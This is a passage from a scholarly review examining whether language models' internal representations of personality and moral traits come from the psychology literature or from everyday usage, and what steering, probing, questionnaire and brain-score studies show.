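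The figure of 0.80 assumes that removing the literature doesn't change the 0.8 chance of a good fit when the theory is true. If some of that fit came from the literature, the chance might fall to 0.6, and a good fit would then raise belief to 0.75. The figure also assumes that ordinary usage rarely shows the structure unless minds have it. If shared stereotypes would produce the fit half the time anyway, the 0.2 chance of a good fit when the theory is false becomes 0.5, and belief rises only to 0.62. Removing a theory's literature therefore addresses the literature explanation but leaves open whether ordinary usage describes people correctly.

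### Published tests in the training text

Many psychological questionnaires are freely available online, so researchers can check whether models have learned them. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four questionnaires, which covered the Big Five, Schwartz's values, the moral foundations and the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy.

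In one task, Han and colleagues gave the models only a questionnaire's name and an item number and asked for the item. They scored how similar the answer was in meaning to the real item, with 1 meaning identical, and for comparison scored a short definition of the trait the item measures in the same way. In another task, the models had to fill in an item's missing keyword. In a third, they had to match an item with a trait or value from a list of those the questionnaire measures. The last column of the table gives their F1 score on this third task, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.2 for the Big Five.

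| Questionnaire | Recalled item | Trait definition | Keywords supplied | Matching items to traits (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five | 0.36 | 0.32 | 34% | 0.96 |
| Schwartz's values | 0.37 | 0.41 | 57% | 0.91 |
| Moral foundations | 0.17 | 0.30 | 35% | 0.95 |
| Dark triad | 0.24 | 0.19 | 31% | 0.93 |

Han and colleagues conclude that the models are strongly contaminated, partly because they matched items to traits almost perfectly. But anyone who knows English can match "is talkative" to extraversion without having seen the questionnaire, so this result doesn't show whether the models had seen it. Recall of the items is better evidence, and it was weak on average. Across the four questionnaires, the models' recalled items scored 0.31 for similarity to the real wording, while general definitions of the traits scored 0.32.

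The strongest models did much better. GPT-5 scored 0.67 for recalling Big Five items and supplied 84% of the items' keywords. A sentence that begins "I see myself as someone who is" could end with hundreds of adjectives, so guessing can't plausibly explain the keyword result. At least some models have learned the questionnaire itself, and larger models tended to recall items better.

Studies of internal geometry often use much smaller models because researchers need access to the activations. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B supplied only 21% and 18% of the Big Five keywords, and their recalled items scored below the definitions. The Qwen model in the personality study is older and smaller than either, so its fit probably doesn't come from memorized questionnaire items. The model could still have learned from an encyclopedia which traits belong together.

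The probing results in *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) are just as ambiguous. Even in fairly small models, linear probes could classify questionnaire items by Big Five trait starting about a fifth of the way through the layers. Such an early signal suggests that the probes rely on word meanings, but a model could also have learned to associate those words with the traits from psychology texts.

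Models' answers to a theory's questionnaires often don't show the theory's structure, as they should if the models were simply repeating the theory. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) cites a study in which the answers formed arbitrary factors that depended mainly on whether agreeing with an item raised or lowered the score, not on the trait the item measured. In another study it cites, models agreed both that they were introverts and that they were extraverts. A model can therefore match items to traits almost perfectly and still give answers that don't reflect those traits. This weakens the literature explanation, though a model's answers about itself needn't follow the structure it uses to represent other people.

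New test materials solve only part of the problem. *GenPT* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaced questionnaires with new inkblots, ambiguous pictures and unfinished sentences, so that a model couldn't recognize a published item. But the training text still included the literature on the theory, and a language model converted the responses into Big Five levels.

Human data can also enter through the prompts. Geng and colleagues used the fictional characters whom volunteers had rated highest and lowest on each trait scale, so the same ratings shaped both matrices. On 220 scales where the prompts worked both with and without names, the correlation was 0.775 with names and 0.635 without. Most of the fit doesn't depend on the names, but the main reported correlation partly reflects what the model knows about famous characters.

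### Counting and removing a theory's literature

For a model with public training data, such as OLMo-2, researchers could measure which trait words go together in documents that mention a theory and in documents that don't, then see which pattern the model's geometry matches. This would be more useful than only counting mentions of the theory, its technical terms and its questionnaire items, because a count would show how much literature there is but not how much it contributes to the fit. Reblitz-Richardson appeals to corpus statistics to interpret OLMo-2's moral directions, but it is unclear whether anyone has compared documents this way for the Big Five or Moral Foundations Theory.

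*Experiences Build Characters* (2026) counts stylistic features of training text, such as the frequency of commands, the variety of the vocabulary and the length of sentences, each chosen as a proxy for a Big Five trait. Long sentences, for example, were expected to make a model seem more conscientious. The study concerns where a model's apparent personality comes from, so it offers little evidence about why traits are arranged as they are inside the model. More encouragingly for the counting approach, Picozzi found that statistics of the training text predicted when models would learn particular facts.

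Retraining would be a more direct test. Researchers could train one model on the full text and another of the same design without the theory's literature. A third, trained with an equal amount of random text removed instead, would show whether losing that much text changes the fit regardless of its content. If the fit survived the removal of the literature, ordinary usage would explain it better than the literature would. It is unclear whether anyone has done this for a psychological theory.

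It would be hard to decide which documents to remove from the training text. The psychiatrist Carl Jung popularized "introvert" and "extravert" in the 1920s, and both are now everyday words. Deleting every document that contains them would remove much ordinary writing about people, but keeping those documents would leave some of the influence of Jung's theory in the text.

### Text older than the theory

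Training a model on text from before a theory existed avoids most of this problem. The Big Five goes back to research in the 1960s and Moral Foundations Theory to the 2000s. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, and a "modern twin" of the same design trained on recent web text. Comparing how well the Big Five fits the two models would come close to the retraining experiment.

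A good fit in talkie would be hard to attribute to the theory's literature, but a weaker fit would be harder to interpret. It could mean that the literature produced the modern fit, that usage has changed since 1930, or just that talkie is a weaker model. Talkie does worse than its twin on standard tests, and it learned from worse data because its text comes from scanned pages. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, though simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

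The date limit is also imperfect, since talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War despite the filtering. Levine and colleagues also used Claude, a current model, to judge the conversational version's answers during training, so a test of the Big Five should use the base version.

Other models have earlier cutoffs for their training text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduces TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model with a base version. Its cutoff excludes Jung's typology as well as the Big Five. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a classical Chinese model trained only on text from before 1840, so researchers could use it to test an older period and another language at once.

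Asking a current model to pretend that it is 1930 is no substitute. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) note in *Time Machine Experiments* that such instructions don't reliably exclude later knowledge. They also warn that even a model trained only on old text doesn't establish what people of the time believed, since archives preserve only some of what was written. Their own experiment used talkie to see whether talking to it changed people's views of the past. No published study appears to have tested the structure of a psychological theory in any of these historical models.

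Psychologists who looked for the Big Five in old novels, however, did not find it. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2020), in *Tracing Personality Structure in Narratives*, analysed 21 novels by Jane Austen and Charles Dickens, treating traits as related when the novelists applied them to the same characters. The resulting factors did not match the Big Five closely. Bauditz, Fetvadjiev and Fischer (2025), in *Personality Concepts in Early 20th-Century American Literature*, did the same for F. Scott Fitzgerald's four novels and settled on seven factors, including theatricality, restraint and civility. When they extracted five factors instead, the average match with modern self-ratings was 0.41, while researchers usually require at least 0.80.

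Taken at face value, these results count against the usage explanation, because if ordinary usage produced the structure, it should also appear in writing that predates the theory. But the Fitzgerald data are very sparse. Bauditz and colleagues recorded 1,713 uses of 456 adjectives for 169 characters, so at least 97% of the possible adjective-character pairs are empty. Their method also counted "not kind" together with "kind". About 20 adjectives tie for the highest loading on the first factor, as they would if Fitzgerald had used each only once, all for the same character. Fitzgerald's five factors matched Austen's no better than they matched modern self-ratings, again averaging 0.41. With so little agreement even between two novelists, the results can't show that ordinary usage lacked the Big Five.

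The dates when trait words entered English suggest a more specific test. Bauditz and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Piedmont and Aycock that found words for openness entered English later than words for the other traits. If models learn the traits from ordinary usage, a model trained on old text should represent openness especially weakly. If they learn them from the modern psychology literature, a current model should represent openness as clearly as the other four traits.

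Studies of word embeddings show that this kind of comparison is feasible. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, learned from the words that appear near it. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) compared embeddings trained on different decades of American English. The associations between women and particular adjectives were most similar in neighbouring decades, as we would expect if embeddings reflect the writing of their time. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (2020) used embeddings for each decade from 1800 to 1999 to track how words gained or lost moral associations. Researchers could use the same embeddings to check whether the groupings in Moral Foundations Theory are older than the theory.

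### Other languages and a discredited typology

Testing a model trained on Hungarian is another way to separate the explanations. Saucier and Goldberg reported a different set of five factors for Hungarian, among other languages, but psychologists in Hungary also publish on the standard Big Five. The model's geometry should match the Hungarian factors if it learns from ordinary usage and the standard ones if it learns from the literature.

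This would be a stronger test than asking whether the Big Five fits English and Hungarian models equally well, because a good fit in both could come from translated textbooks. It is unclear whether anyone has compared model activations with a language's own factor structure. Han and colleagues tested only English questionnaires, so their results don't show how well models have learned the translated versions.

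A theory that is widely known but poorly supported would make a useful control. The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) sorts people into 16 types using four either-or distinctions. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (2025) contrasts it with the Big Five, which has held up better across populations. Wang and colleagues think that MBTI questionnaires are probably in the training text of current models. If the MBTI fitted a model's geometry about as well as the Big Five does, a large literature might be enough to produce a good fit. The control would therefore help estimate the figure that the earlier calculation assumed to be 0.6.

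The control would work only where the two theories disagree. Both distinguish introverts from extraverts, so MBTI would partly fit even a model that had learned only from ordinary usage. A better test would be whether the model separates people into distinct types, as MBTI predicts, or places them along continuous scales. Astrology might be an even better control, since it assigns traits to twelve star signs and has a large popular literature. If the model represented "stubborn" and "reliable" as similar only when a prompt mentioned Taurus, it would have learned the astrological grouping without using it to represent people in general. No study appears to have directly compared MBTI and the Big Five in a model's activations.

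### Controlling for word co-occurrence

Another approach is to ask how much of a fit comes simply from which words occur together. Researchers can build a matrix C that records how often each pair of concepts appears close together in text. They then calculate the correlation between the model's matrix A and the human or theoretical matrix B after removing what each shares with C:

r(A, B | C) = (r_AB − r_AC × r_BC) / √((1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_BC²)).

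If both matrices in the personality study had a correlation of 0.6 with co-occurrence, controlling for co-occurrence would lower the study's correlation of 0.765 to (0.765 − 0.36) / 0.64, or 0.63. Most of the fit would remain despite these strong correlations with co-occurrence.

The best available figures come from outside psychology and don't concern personality or morality. Picozzi's match between language and vision models lost only about a sixth of its strength under a control of this kind. At least 98% of the agreement between language models' next-word probabilities remained after Picozzi controlled for the best prediction from short word sequences in the training text. These results suggest that models learn more than simple word counts.

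The control also can't distinguish the literature explanation from the usage explanation. A textbook puts "organized" and "punctual" in the same list, and a novelist applies them to the same character, so both make the words co-occur. If the fit disappeared, either explanation could be right. If it survived, the model might still have learned a subtler pattern from text, for instance that writers describe organized and punctual people as doing similar things. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to measure co-occurrence in psychological writing and in other writing, and control for each in turn.

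Word co-occurrence alone can carry much psychological structure. Researchers have even predicted the correlations between people's questionnaire answers from the wording of the items. *Embedded Personalities* (Müller and Degaetano-Ortlieb, 2025) found that word embeddings trained on news articles sorted 100 adjectives into five groups that largely matched the Big Five. News articles contain little personality theory, so the groups appear to reflect ordinary usage, but they may also reflect how the adjectives were chosen. Müller and Degaetano-Ortlieb chose 20 for each trait, and half of the list came from asking ChatGPT for Big Five adjectives. Five sets of related words would probably form five groups in any reasonable embedding. A fairer test would start with a list that nobody had selected to fit the theory.

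Other properties of words can produce a match. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the similarity between human and model judgements of words to concreteness, which separates words like "table" from words like "justice". Trait words are nearly all abstract, so how favourable they are matters more than how concrete they are. A model that only separated good traits from bad ones would still correlate with human ratings.

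## The case that a better fit tells us about the model

A model that learned the Big Five from psychology textbooks still contains the Big Five. If researchers only want to describe the model, it matters much less whether a structure came from a theory's literature or from ordinary usage. They also no longer need to ask whether the model provides evidence beyond its training text, because they are studying the model itself. Conclusions about the model are therefore the safest to draw, but they vary widely in strength.

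A model *encodes* a trait such as conscientiousness if its activations distinguish conscientious people from careless ones. It *uses* the trait if those activations affect what it writes, for instance when it predicts how a careless character will treat a deadline. It *has* the trait if it is conscientious itself, which would mean something like checking its work and finishing tasks across many situations. A careless novelist can still write a convincing conscientious character, so it is possible to encode and use a trait without having it.

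A good fit is direct evidence that a model encodes the traits a theory describes, weaker evidence that it uses that encoding, and almost no evidence that it has the traits itself. Geng and colleagues, for example, obtained their directions by prompting a model to respond as fictional characters. If the model can portray cunning and honest characters equally well, this method will yield much the same directions whether the model's own behaviour is cunning or honest, so the likelihood ratio for the claim that the model is cunning will be close to 1.

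### Weber's law and the layers that matter

The clearest test of whether a model uses what it encodes comes from the psychology of perception. Weber's law holds that the smallest difference people can notice between two quantities is proportional to their size. Someone who can only just tell 110 grams from 100 will only just tell about 1,100 grams from 1,000. Logarithmic spacing would produce this pattern, because it puts 10 and 20 as far apart as 100 and 200. With linear spacing, 100 and 200 would be ten times as far apart as 10 and 20.

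Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, tested whether logarithmic or linear spacing better describes how language models represent numbers, durations and distances. The two main models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Logarithmic spacing fitted better for every type of quantity at every layer in the later half of both models, a total of 96 comparisons. For numbers in Llama, the correlations at the best layers were 0.93 to 0.96 with logarithmic spacing and 0.51 to 0.69 with linear spacing.

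Cacioli then tested whether the models use this geometry to compare quantities, with questions such as whether "three dozen" is more than "twenty-eight". For each model, Cacioli shifted the activations along the direction for magnitude and measured how much the probability of the model's answer changed. The specificity ratio is this change divided by the average change from shifting along ten random directions. A ratio of 1 means that the magnitude direction affects the answer no more than a random one does.

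| Model | Layer | Match with logarithmic spacing | Specificity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 5 | Weaker | 4.07 |
| Llama | 23 | Strongest | 1.22 |
| Mistral | 13 | Weaker | 2.85 |
| Mistral | 22 | Strongest | 2.29 |

In Llama, the layer with the best fit had almost no specific effect, while an early layer with a weaker fit had a clear one. The two layers differed much less in Mistral, so Llama provides most of the evidence that a layer's geometry can fit a theory well even if the model makes little use of it. The effects were also small. At Llama's early layer, the shift moved the probability by 2.8 percentage points on average.

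Cacioli registered the hypotheses before collecting data, but the registered plan listed the comparison of layers as exploratory. The main causal test, which used plain numerals, failed. The models compared these numerals almost perfectly, so a shift in activations had little room to change their answers. The magnitude direction is also uncertain, because Cacioli fitted 4,096 weights to only 26 numbers. The late layers may use magnitude in a way that no single direction captures.

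Even with these reservations, the result is a reason to be careful about choosing layers by fit. Geng and colleagues use the best-matching layer for their main correlation. That layer is a reasonable place to look for encoding, but it isn't necessarily the one that shapes what the model writes about a character.

Both models spaced durations and distances logarithmically, yet they answered comparison questions about them at chance. This would be an even clearer case of a model encoding a quantity without using it, except that many of the questions mixed units, such as "1 year" and "200 days", so the models may have failed at converting units rather than at comparing magnitudes. The registered plan called for a single-unit version if this problem arose, but Cacioli did not run it.

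### Steering personality traits

In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) looked for the Big Five in a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They had it answer a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and briefly explain every answer. They then put each character's explanations into a new prompt, asked the model ten ordinary questions, and fitted a regression that predicted the trait scores from its activations. The regression weights gave one direction per trait at each layer.

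The five directions were nearly perpendicular, as the Big Five predicts for traits from different families. They also separated adjectives for the high end of a trait from adjectives for the low end, although the regression had not used those adjectives. These results are good evidence that Llama encodes the Big Five. But Llama produced both the scores and the activations, so the directions reflect how it organizes the Big Five, whether or not it scored the characters correctly.

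To test whether the model uses the extraversion direction, Frising and Balcells added a multiple of it to the activations and asked the model to choose the five statements that best fitted its persona from a list of five extraverted and five introverted ones. With the best version of the direction, increasing the multiple moved the choices steadily from one set to the other. But when the prompt also described an extraverted character, adding the direction had no observable effect. It also had little visible effect on open-ended answers, though Frising and Balcells read those answers rather than scoring them.

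The failure with a character description is puzzling, because the directions came from prompts that contained such descriptions. Steering may have failed because it changed only the last token of the prompt, while a description fills many tokens that can influence the answer. The experiment therefore shows that the direction can affect output when nothing else specifies a personality, but not that the model relies on it when portraying a character without steering. Steering along moral foundations raises the same problem.

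Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, found a different gap between geometry and output. Working with two smaller models, they extracted a steering direction for each Big Five trait and removed the overlap between them. For two directions of length one, the standard way to do this is

v₂′ = v₂ − (v₂ · v₁) v₁.

If v₁ is (1, 0) and v₂ is (0.6, 0.8), the formula turns v₂ into (0, 0.8), which is perpendicular to v₁. Steering one trait still changed the others after Bhandari and colleagues made the directions fully perpendicular.

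Later layers can combine signals that are separate at the layer where a researcher measures them, so the angle between two directions doesn't determine how their effects on output interact. A theory could match every angle in a similarity matrix and still wrongly predict what happens when one trait changes. To test how the model uses these directions, researchers could instead measure how much steering each trait shifts every other trait, and compare the results with the theory.

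### Predicting one questionnaire from another

*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) includes such a table and measures geometry and output in the same models. The study started with 272 Taiwanese university students who had completed seven questionnaires on personality, empathy, mood, loneliness and related subjects, which yielded 16 scores per student. Hsu and colleagues gave a model one student's answers to one questionnaire and had it predict that student's answers to the other six. They repeated this for every student and questionnaire, with 14 models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families.

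The larger models reproduced the human pattern of correlations and exaggerated it. Hsu and colleagues measured the exaggeration as the slope of a line relating each model's correlations to the students'. A slope of 1.5 means that when two human correlations differ by 0.2, the model's differ by 0.3. Slopes ranged from about 0.5 in the smallest models to 1.53 in Qwen 14B Instruct. Random error in the students' answers weakens the human correlations, which could make a model's look exaggerated. After correcting for this error, slopes were still 1.19 to 1.39 in the models with at least 7 billion parameters.

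Hsu and colleagues measured geometry by giving each model an invented set of answers that scored as high as possible on one score and randomly on the rest, then a set that scored as low as possible on that score. They had the model respond to open-ended questions under each set and took the difference between the average activations. The resulting 16 directions matched the human correlations in the three largest instruction-tuned models, at 0.66, 0.42 and 0.37. In the seven base models, the match never exceeded 0.14. Similar wording in the questionnaires explained almost none of the match.

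Across the 14 models, the strength of this geometry correlated with the exaggeration at 0.68 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.87), and at 0.69 after controlling for model size. Much of the relationship comes from the difference between three large models with clear geometry and eleven others with little, although dropping any one model leaves the correlation between 0.58 and 0.74.

The correlation could arise because the models use the geometry, or because instruction tuning strengthens the geometry and the exaggeration independently. The geometry can't be necessary for exaggeration, since Qwen 14B Base had a slope of 1.28 with almost no measured geometry. The steering effects are more direct evidence, but they were mixed. In one run on Llama 8B Instruct, they matched the human correlations at 0.28, which was statistically significant. A second run with differently extracted directions gave 0.14,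 which was not.

Hsu and colleagues became more cautious about this evidence. In their abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, they concluded that differences in output "primarily reflect how these representations are read out". In the later version of the paper, they acknowledged that the results do not identify a causal path from the directions to the answers.

A second measure in the same study gives very different results for the base models. Hsu and colleagues trained probes to predict a student's answers from the model's activations, then calculated the correlations among the predicted scores.

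| Model | Match using directions | Match using trained probes | Exaggeration (slope) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B Base | −0.06 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 0.37 | 0.83 | 1.35 |
| Qwen 14B Base | 0.13 | 0.82 | 1.28 |
| Qwen 14B Instruct | 0.66 | 0.84 | 1.53 |

The probes recover the human structure about as fully from the base models as from the tuned ones, and even the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, scored 0.73 on this measure. But a high score for a trained probe is weak evidence that the model has learned how the traits relate, because the probes were trained on the students' real answers and could have picked up the human correlations there. The model would only have to carry the answers in its prompt forward to the last token, and the probe could learn from the training data that lonely students tend to be less satisfied with life.

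The directions have the opposite weakness. They depend on the model keeping up an invented personality when it answers open-ended questions, and a base model may fail to do that even if it encodes how traits relate. Cacioli's results make this explanation more plausible. The base version of Llama 8B had a number geometry as strong as the tuned version's, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.94, when measured with plain sentences that didn't ask it to play a role.

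The fit was weaker in base models when measured with directions, as one would expect if human raters had contributed to it. Hsu and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may organize personality information already present in the base model, because it rewards consistent roles and responses that people like, but they did not test this. A measurement that works equally well without role-play would help distinguish a real change in geometry from a change in how well models follow instructions.

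### From using a trait to having it

*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) applies a strict standard for psychological measurement that Borsboom and colleagues proposed in 2004. A test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists in the test-taker and changes in it cause changes in the score. A match between a model's geometry and a theory doesn't establish either condition for the model's own traits.

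The first condition is harder to meet for some traits than for others. Lin points out that human anxiety presupposes experience of time, a persistent self and a body that threats can harm, and nobody has established that language models have these. Conscientiousness can mean just a stable tendency to behave in certain ways, which a model could have without any inner life. Current models may lack even that. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren't Human*, compared models' test responses with six defining characteristics of personality and found that the responses fully met none of them.

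The Big Five raises a further difficulty because it describes how people differ from one another. A single model's activations can accurately represent those differences, but researchers would have to compare many models to learn whether models themselves differ along the same five dimensions.

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, made that comparison with 244 models from 49 families. They first checked whether the items of five Big Five questionnaires made sense for a language model. The original items fell short of an adequate standard, but items adapted for models could reach it. When the models answered the best questionnaire, differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Four of the five factors also collapsed into one, with correlations of at least 0.92. Comparisons with base models suggested that alignment training,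 which teaches models to behave as their developers intend, had shifted the scores towards socially desirable traits.

One explanation for such results is that a model's answers depend more on the response scale than on the question. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested this with a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, comparing 56 models with 20,993 people. Some items are forward-keyed, so that agreeing with "I worry about things" raises the neuroticism score. Others are reverse-keyed, so that agreeing with "I keep my cool" lowers it. If θ is a respondent's trait level, b a general tendency to give high or low answers, and m the midpoint of the scale, the expected averages are

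forward items: θ + b

reverse items: 2m − θ + b.

The midpoint of a five-point scale is 3. An anxious person who averages 4 on the forward items and 2 on the reverse items has a trait level of 4 and no bias. A model that answers 4 to every item has a trait level of 3 and a bias of 1. Five of the 56 models gave the same answer to every item.

The trait moves the two averages in opposite directions and the bias moves them together, so their correlation across respondents shows whether the trait or the bias varies more. For neuroticism, the correlation (r) was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models. If the two averages vary equally, the share of the variance due to bias is (1 + r)/2, which gives 9% for people and 84% for models. Across all five traits, Meyer and colleagues attribute 9% to 16% of the variation between people to bias, and 81% to 90% of the variation between models. Ten proprietary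 models, the most capable in the study, were less biased than the other models but still more biased than people.

These studies undermine questionnaires as a way to find out which traits a model has. They do not show that models lack stable traits, because a model's behaviour may differ from its answers about itself. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared the two. Contreras gave 25 models a questionnaire about habits on which models are known to differ, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and had 151 people rate how the same models responded to ordinary requests.

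The answers formed five stable factors: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. But their average correlation with the human ratings was only 0.09. Llama 4 Maverick's answers put it slightly below average on guardedness, while the raters placed it far above average. The human ratings had an average correlation of 0.51 with those of three language models that judged the same behaviour, so they were not just noise. People can therefore see consistent differences between models that don't show up in the models' own answers.

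### The defence of personality tests

Researchers who defend personality tests for models can point to a 2025 study by Serapio-García and colleagues, which Contreras cites. The study covered 18 models and found that personality scores were reliable and valid for some of them under particular prompts, with stronger evidence for larger and instruction-tuned models. Serapio-García and colleagues could also prompt a model to take on a chosen personality profile, which then showed in the text it wrote.

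This is compatible with the results of Zierahn and colleagues because they compared different models, while Serapio-García and colleagues varied the personality that a prompt called for. An actor can play a shy character and an outgoing one so consistently that questionnaires filled in for each character would give reliable scores that match the performances. That would be good evidence that the actor understands shyness, but not that the actor is shy. Similarly, reliable scores under personality prompts support encoding and use.

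Even within a role, a reliable score may not predict behaviour well. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that models prompted with personas gave Big Five answers about as internally consistent as people's, but the answers correlated with behaviour on the study's tasks at only 0.06 to 0.07. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the Big Five and the tasks, so the scores might predict other behaviour better.

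*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) offers a narrower defence. It found that questionnaire profiles contain stable information about individual models, although models are harder to recognize from their profiles across languages than within one. It concludes that the profiles are "neither arbitrary prompt artefacts nor prompt invariant", and does not claim to measure personality. But the response bias that Meyer and colleagues describe can also be stable and specific to a model, so a model that answers 4 to everything is easy to recognize even though its profile reveals nothing about its character.

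A defender could also argue that the 3% figure may reflect models having similar personalities rather than none, because developers may have trained them towards the same polite and helpful manner. If everyone were equally agreeable, agreeableness would explain none of the differences between people, but people would still be agreeable. The shift towards desirable traits after alignment training fits this view, but it also fits the view that training mainly changes how models answer questions about themselves. Only observations of the models' behaviour can separate the two.

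### Whether a human theory is the right vocabulary

Comparing two theories of human psychology can only show which fits better. If models differ in ways that neither theory describes, the better-fitting one may still describe them poorly. None of Contreras's five factors correlated reliably with any Big Five trait, and the Big Five has no scale for refusing harmless requests.

*Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) built an alternative from the models' own output. Ye and colleagues adapted the lexical method that produced the Big Five, using text written by models in place of a dictionary. They used language models to extract statements that expressed a value, name the value and remove near-duplicates. They then measured these values in the free-form answers of 33 models, each under 21 prompts designed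 to bring out particular values, and found five main dimensions, which they named social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality.

They compared this system with two versions of Schwartz's theory, one with four broad values and one with ten narrower ones. Two standard indices measured how well each system accounted for the correlations among the models' values. A third test measured how often each system correctly predicted which of two models was safer.

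| Value system | CFI (higher is better) | RMSEA (lower is better) | Safety prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five factors from model output | 0.68 | 0.12 | 87% |
| Schwartz, four values | 0.56 | 0.10 | 81% |
| Schwartz, ten values | 0.23 | 0.11 | 74% |

The new system did better on CFI and on safety, but slightly worse on RMSEA. None of the three fits well, since researchers usually look for a CFI of at least 0.90. The safety scores varied by 9 to 16 percentage points, so the six-point lead over the four-value version is uncertain.

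The comparison also favoured the new system. Ye and colleagues derived its factors from half of their measurements and tested them on the other half, but both halves came from the same models and used the same list of values. Schwartz's theory was not fitted to these measurements. To test it, they had to sort values taken from model output into Schwartz's categories by similarity of meaning, so a poor fit could come from the sorting as much as from the theory.

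The new system keeps some of Schwartz's structure. Its five factors form a circle, as Schwartz's values do, with social responsibility close to rule-following, and risk-taking on the opposite side. This could mean that models share part of the structure of human values. It could also reflect the method, because language models named and scored the values, using words such as "empathy" and "equity" that people apply to one another.

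Models learn about people by predicting what people write, so a human theory is a natural vocabulary for what they encode about people. There is less reason to expect the same theory to describe how models behave. Lin proposes "computational analogs", concepts that play a similar explanatory role to human traits without assuming human mechanisms. An analog of conscientiousness, for example, might be a tendency to structure responses systematically and keep their format consistent with a goal. Researchers could measure that tendency in several versions of one model and check whether the versions that show more of it lie further along the model's conscientiousness direction when no prompt assigns them a role. A positive result would connect the model's encoding of a human trait with a trait of its own.

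## Brain scores and whether the best-fitting candidate is the right one

Researchers rank the candidates and assume that the one with the highest score is the best match. They have tested this assumption longest with brain scores, where the candidates are language models and the target is a set of recordings from human brains. An influential ranking from 2021 seemed to show what the brain's language system is for. Researchers have since found that much of that ranking depended on how the data were split and on simple factors that nobody had ruled out.

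### From word prediction to predictive processing

Predictive processing, also called predictive coding, is the theory that the brain constantly guesses what it is about to perceive and uses its errors to improve the next guess. A listener who hears "better late than" already expects "never". Language models learn by making the same kind of guess, so the theory seems to gain support if the models that guess best also resemble the brain most.

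Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, compared 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. Ten people read short passages in a functional MRI (fMRI) scanner, which tracks blood flow in the brain. Five people with electrodes on the surface of the brain read sentences one word at a time, and five others listened to stories in a scanner. For each model, Schrimpf and colleagues reported the best layer's brain score on held-out material, divided by a noise ceiling.

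If a recording is the sum of a response to the sentence and independent noise, even a perfect prediction of the response correlates with the recording at only

ceiling = √(variance of the response / total variance).

The estimated ceilings were 0.32 for the passages, 0.17 for the electrode recordings and 0.20 for the stories. On this simple account, only about 10%, 3% and 4% of the variance is predictable. GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) reached nearly 100% of the ceiling on the passages and the electrode recordings, and 32% on the stories. A score of 100% on the passages means a correlation of about 0.32. Dividing by the ceiling doesn't change the order of the models on a given set of recordings, but it affects how much seems left to explain. If the true ceiling for the passages were 0.40, the same predictions would score 80%.

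Models that were better at predicting the next word had higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44 across models. They were also better at predicting how long 180 people spent reading each word of a story. Skill at other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or follows from another, showed no such relationship with brain scores. From these results, Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that they had "computationally explicit evidence that predictive processing fundamentally shapes the language comprehension mechanisms" of the brain.

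This was a better argument than a single high score would have been, because rival accounts of the brain's objective could have scored higher. It was harder to explain why an untrained GPT2-XL, with random weights, still averaged about 51% of the ceiling across the three sets of recordings. Schrimpf and colleagues suggested that the model's design might already resemble the brain's.

### Useful features instead of prediction

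Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, offered an alternative explanation of the 2021 correlation. To predict the next word well, a model has to pick up parts of speech, topics and which noun a pronoun refers to. If the brain responds to such features, a model that has learned them will fit brain activity well, whether or not the brain is predicting anything.

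One study tested how well 97 representations from language models, translation models and simpler tools fit fMRI recordings of five people, who had each listened to about five hours of podcast stories. How well a representation predicted the next word correlated with its brain fit at 0.847. The study also measured each representation's general usefulness by how well a 20-dimensional summary of it could predict the other 96. General usefulness correlated with brain fit at 0.864, which was not significantly different from the correlation for next-word prediction.

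Their third, deliberately absurd measure was how well a representation predicted the features of an English-to-German translation model. It correlated with brain fit at 0.780. By the reasoning of the 2021 study, this would suggest that the brain processes English to translate it into German, but none of the five listeners spoke German fluently.

Antonello and Huth argue that the inference runs in the wrong direction. If the brain encodes a feature, a model that encodes it should fit better, other things being equal, but it doesn't follow that the brain has every feature that well-fitting models share. They add that much of the evidence from brain scores would probably look the same if the brain did no predictive coding, which means that this evidence has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

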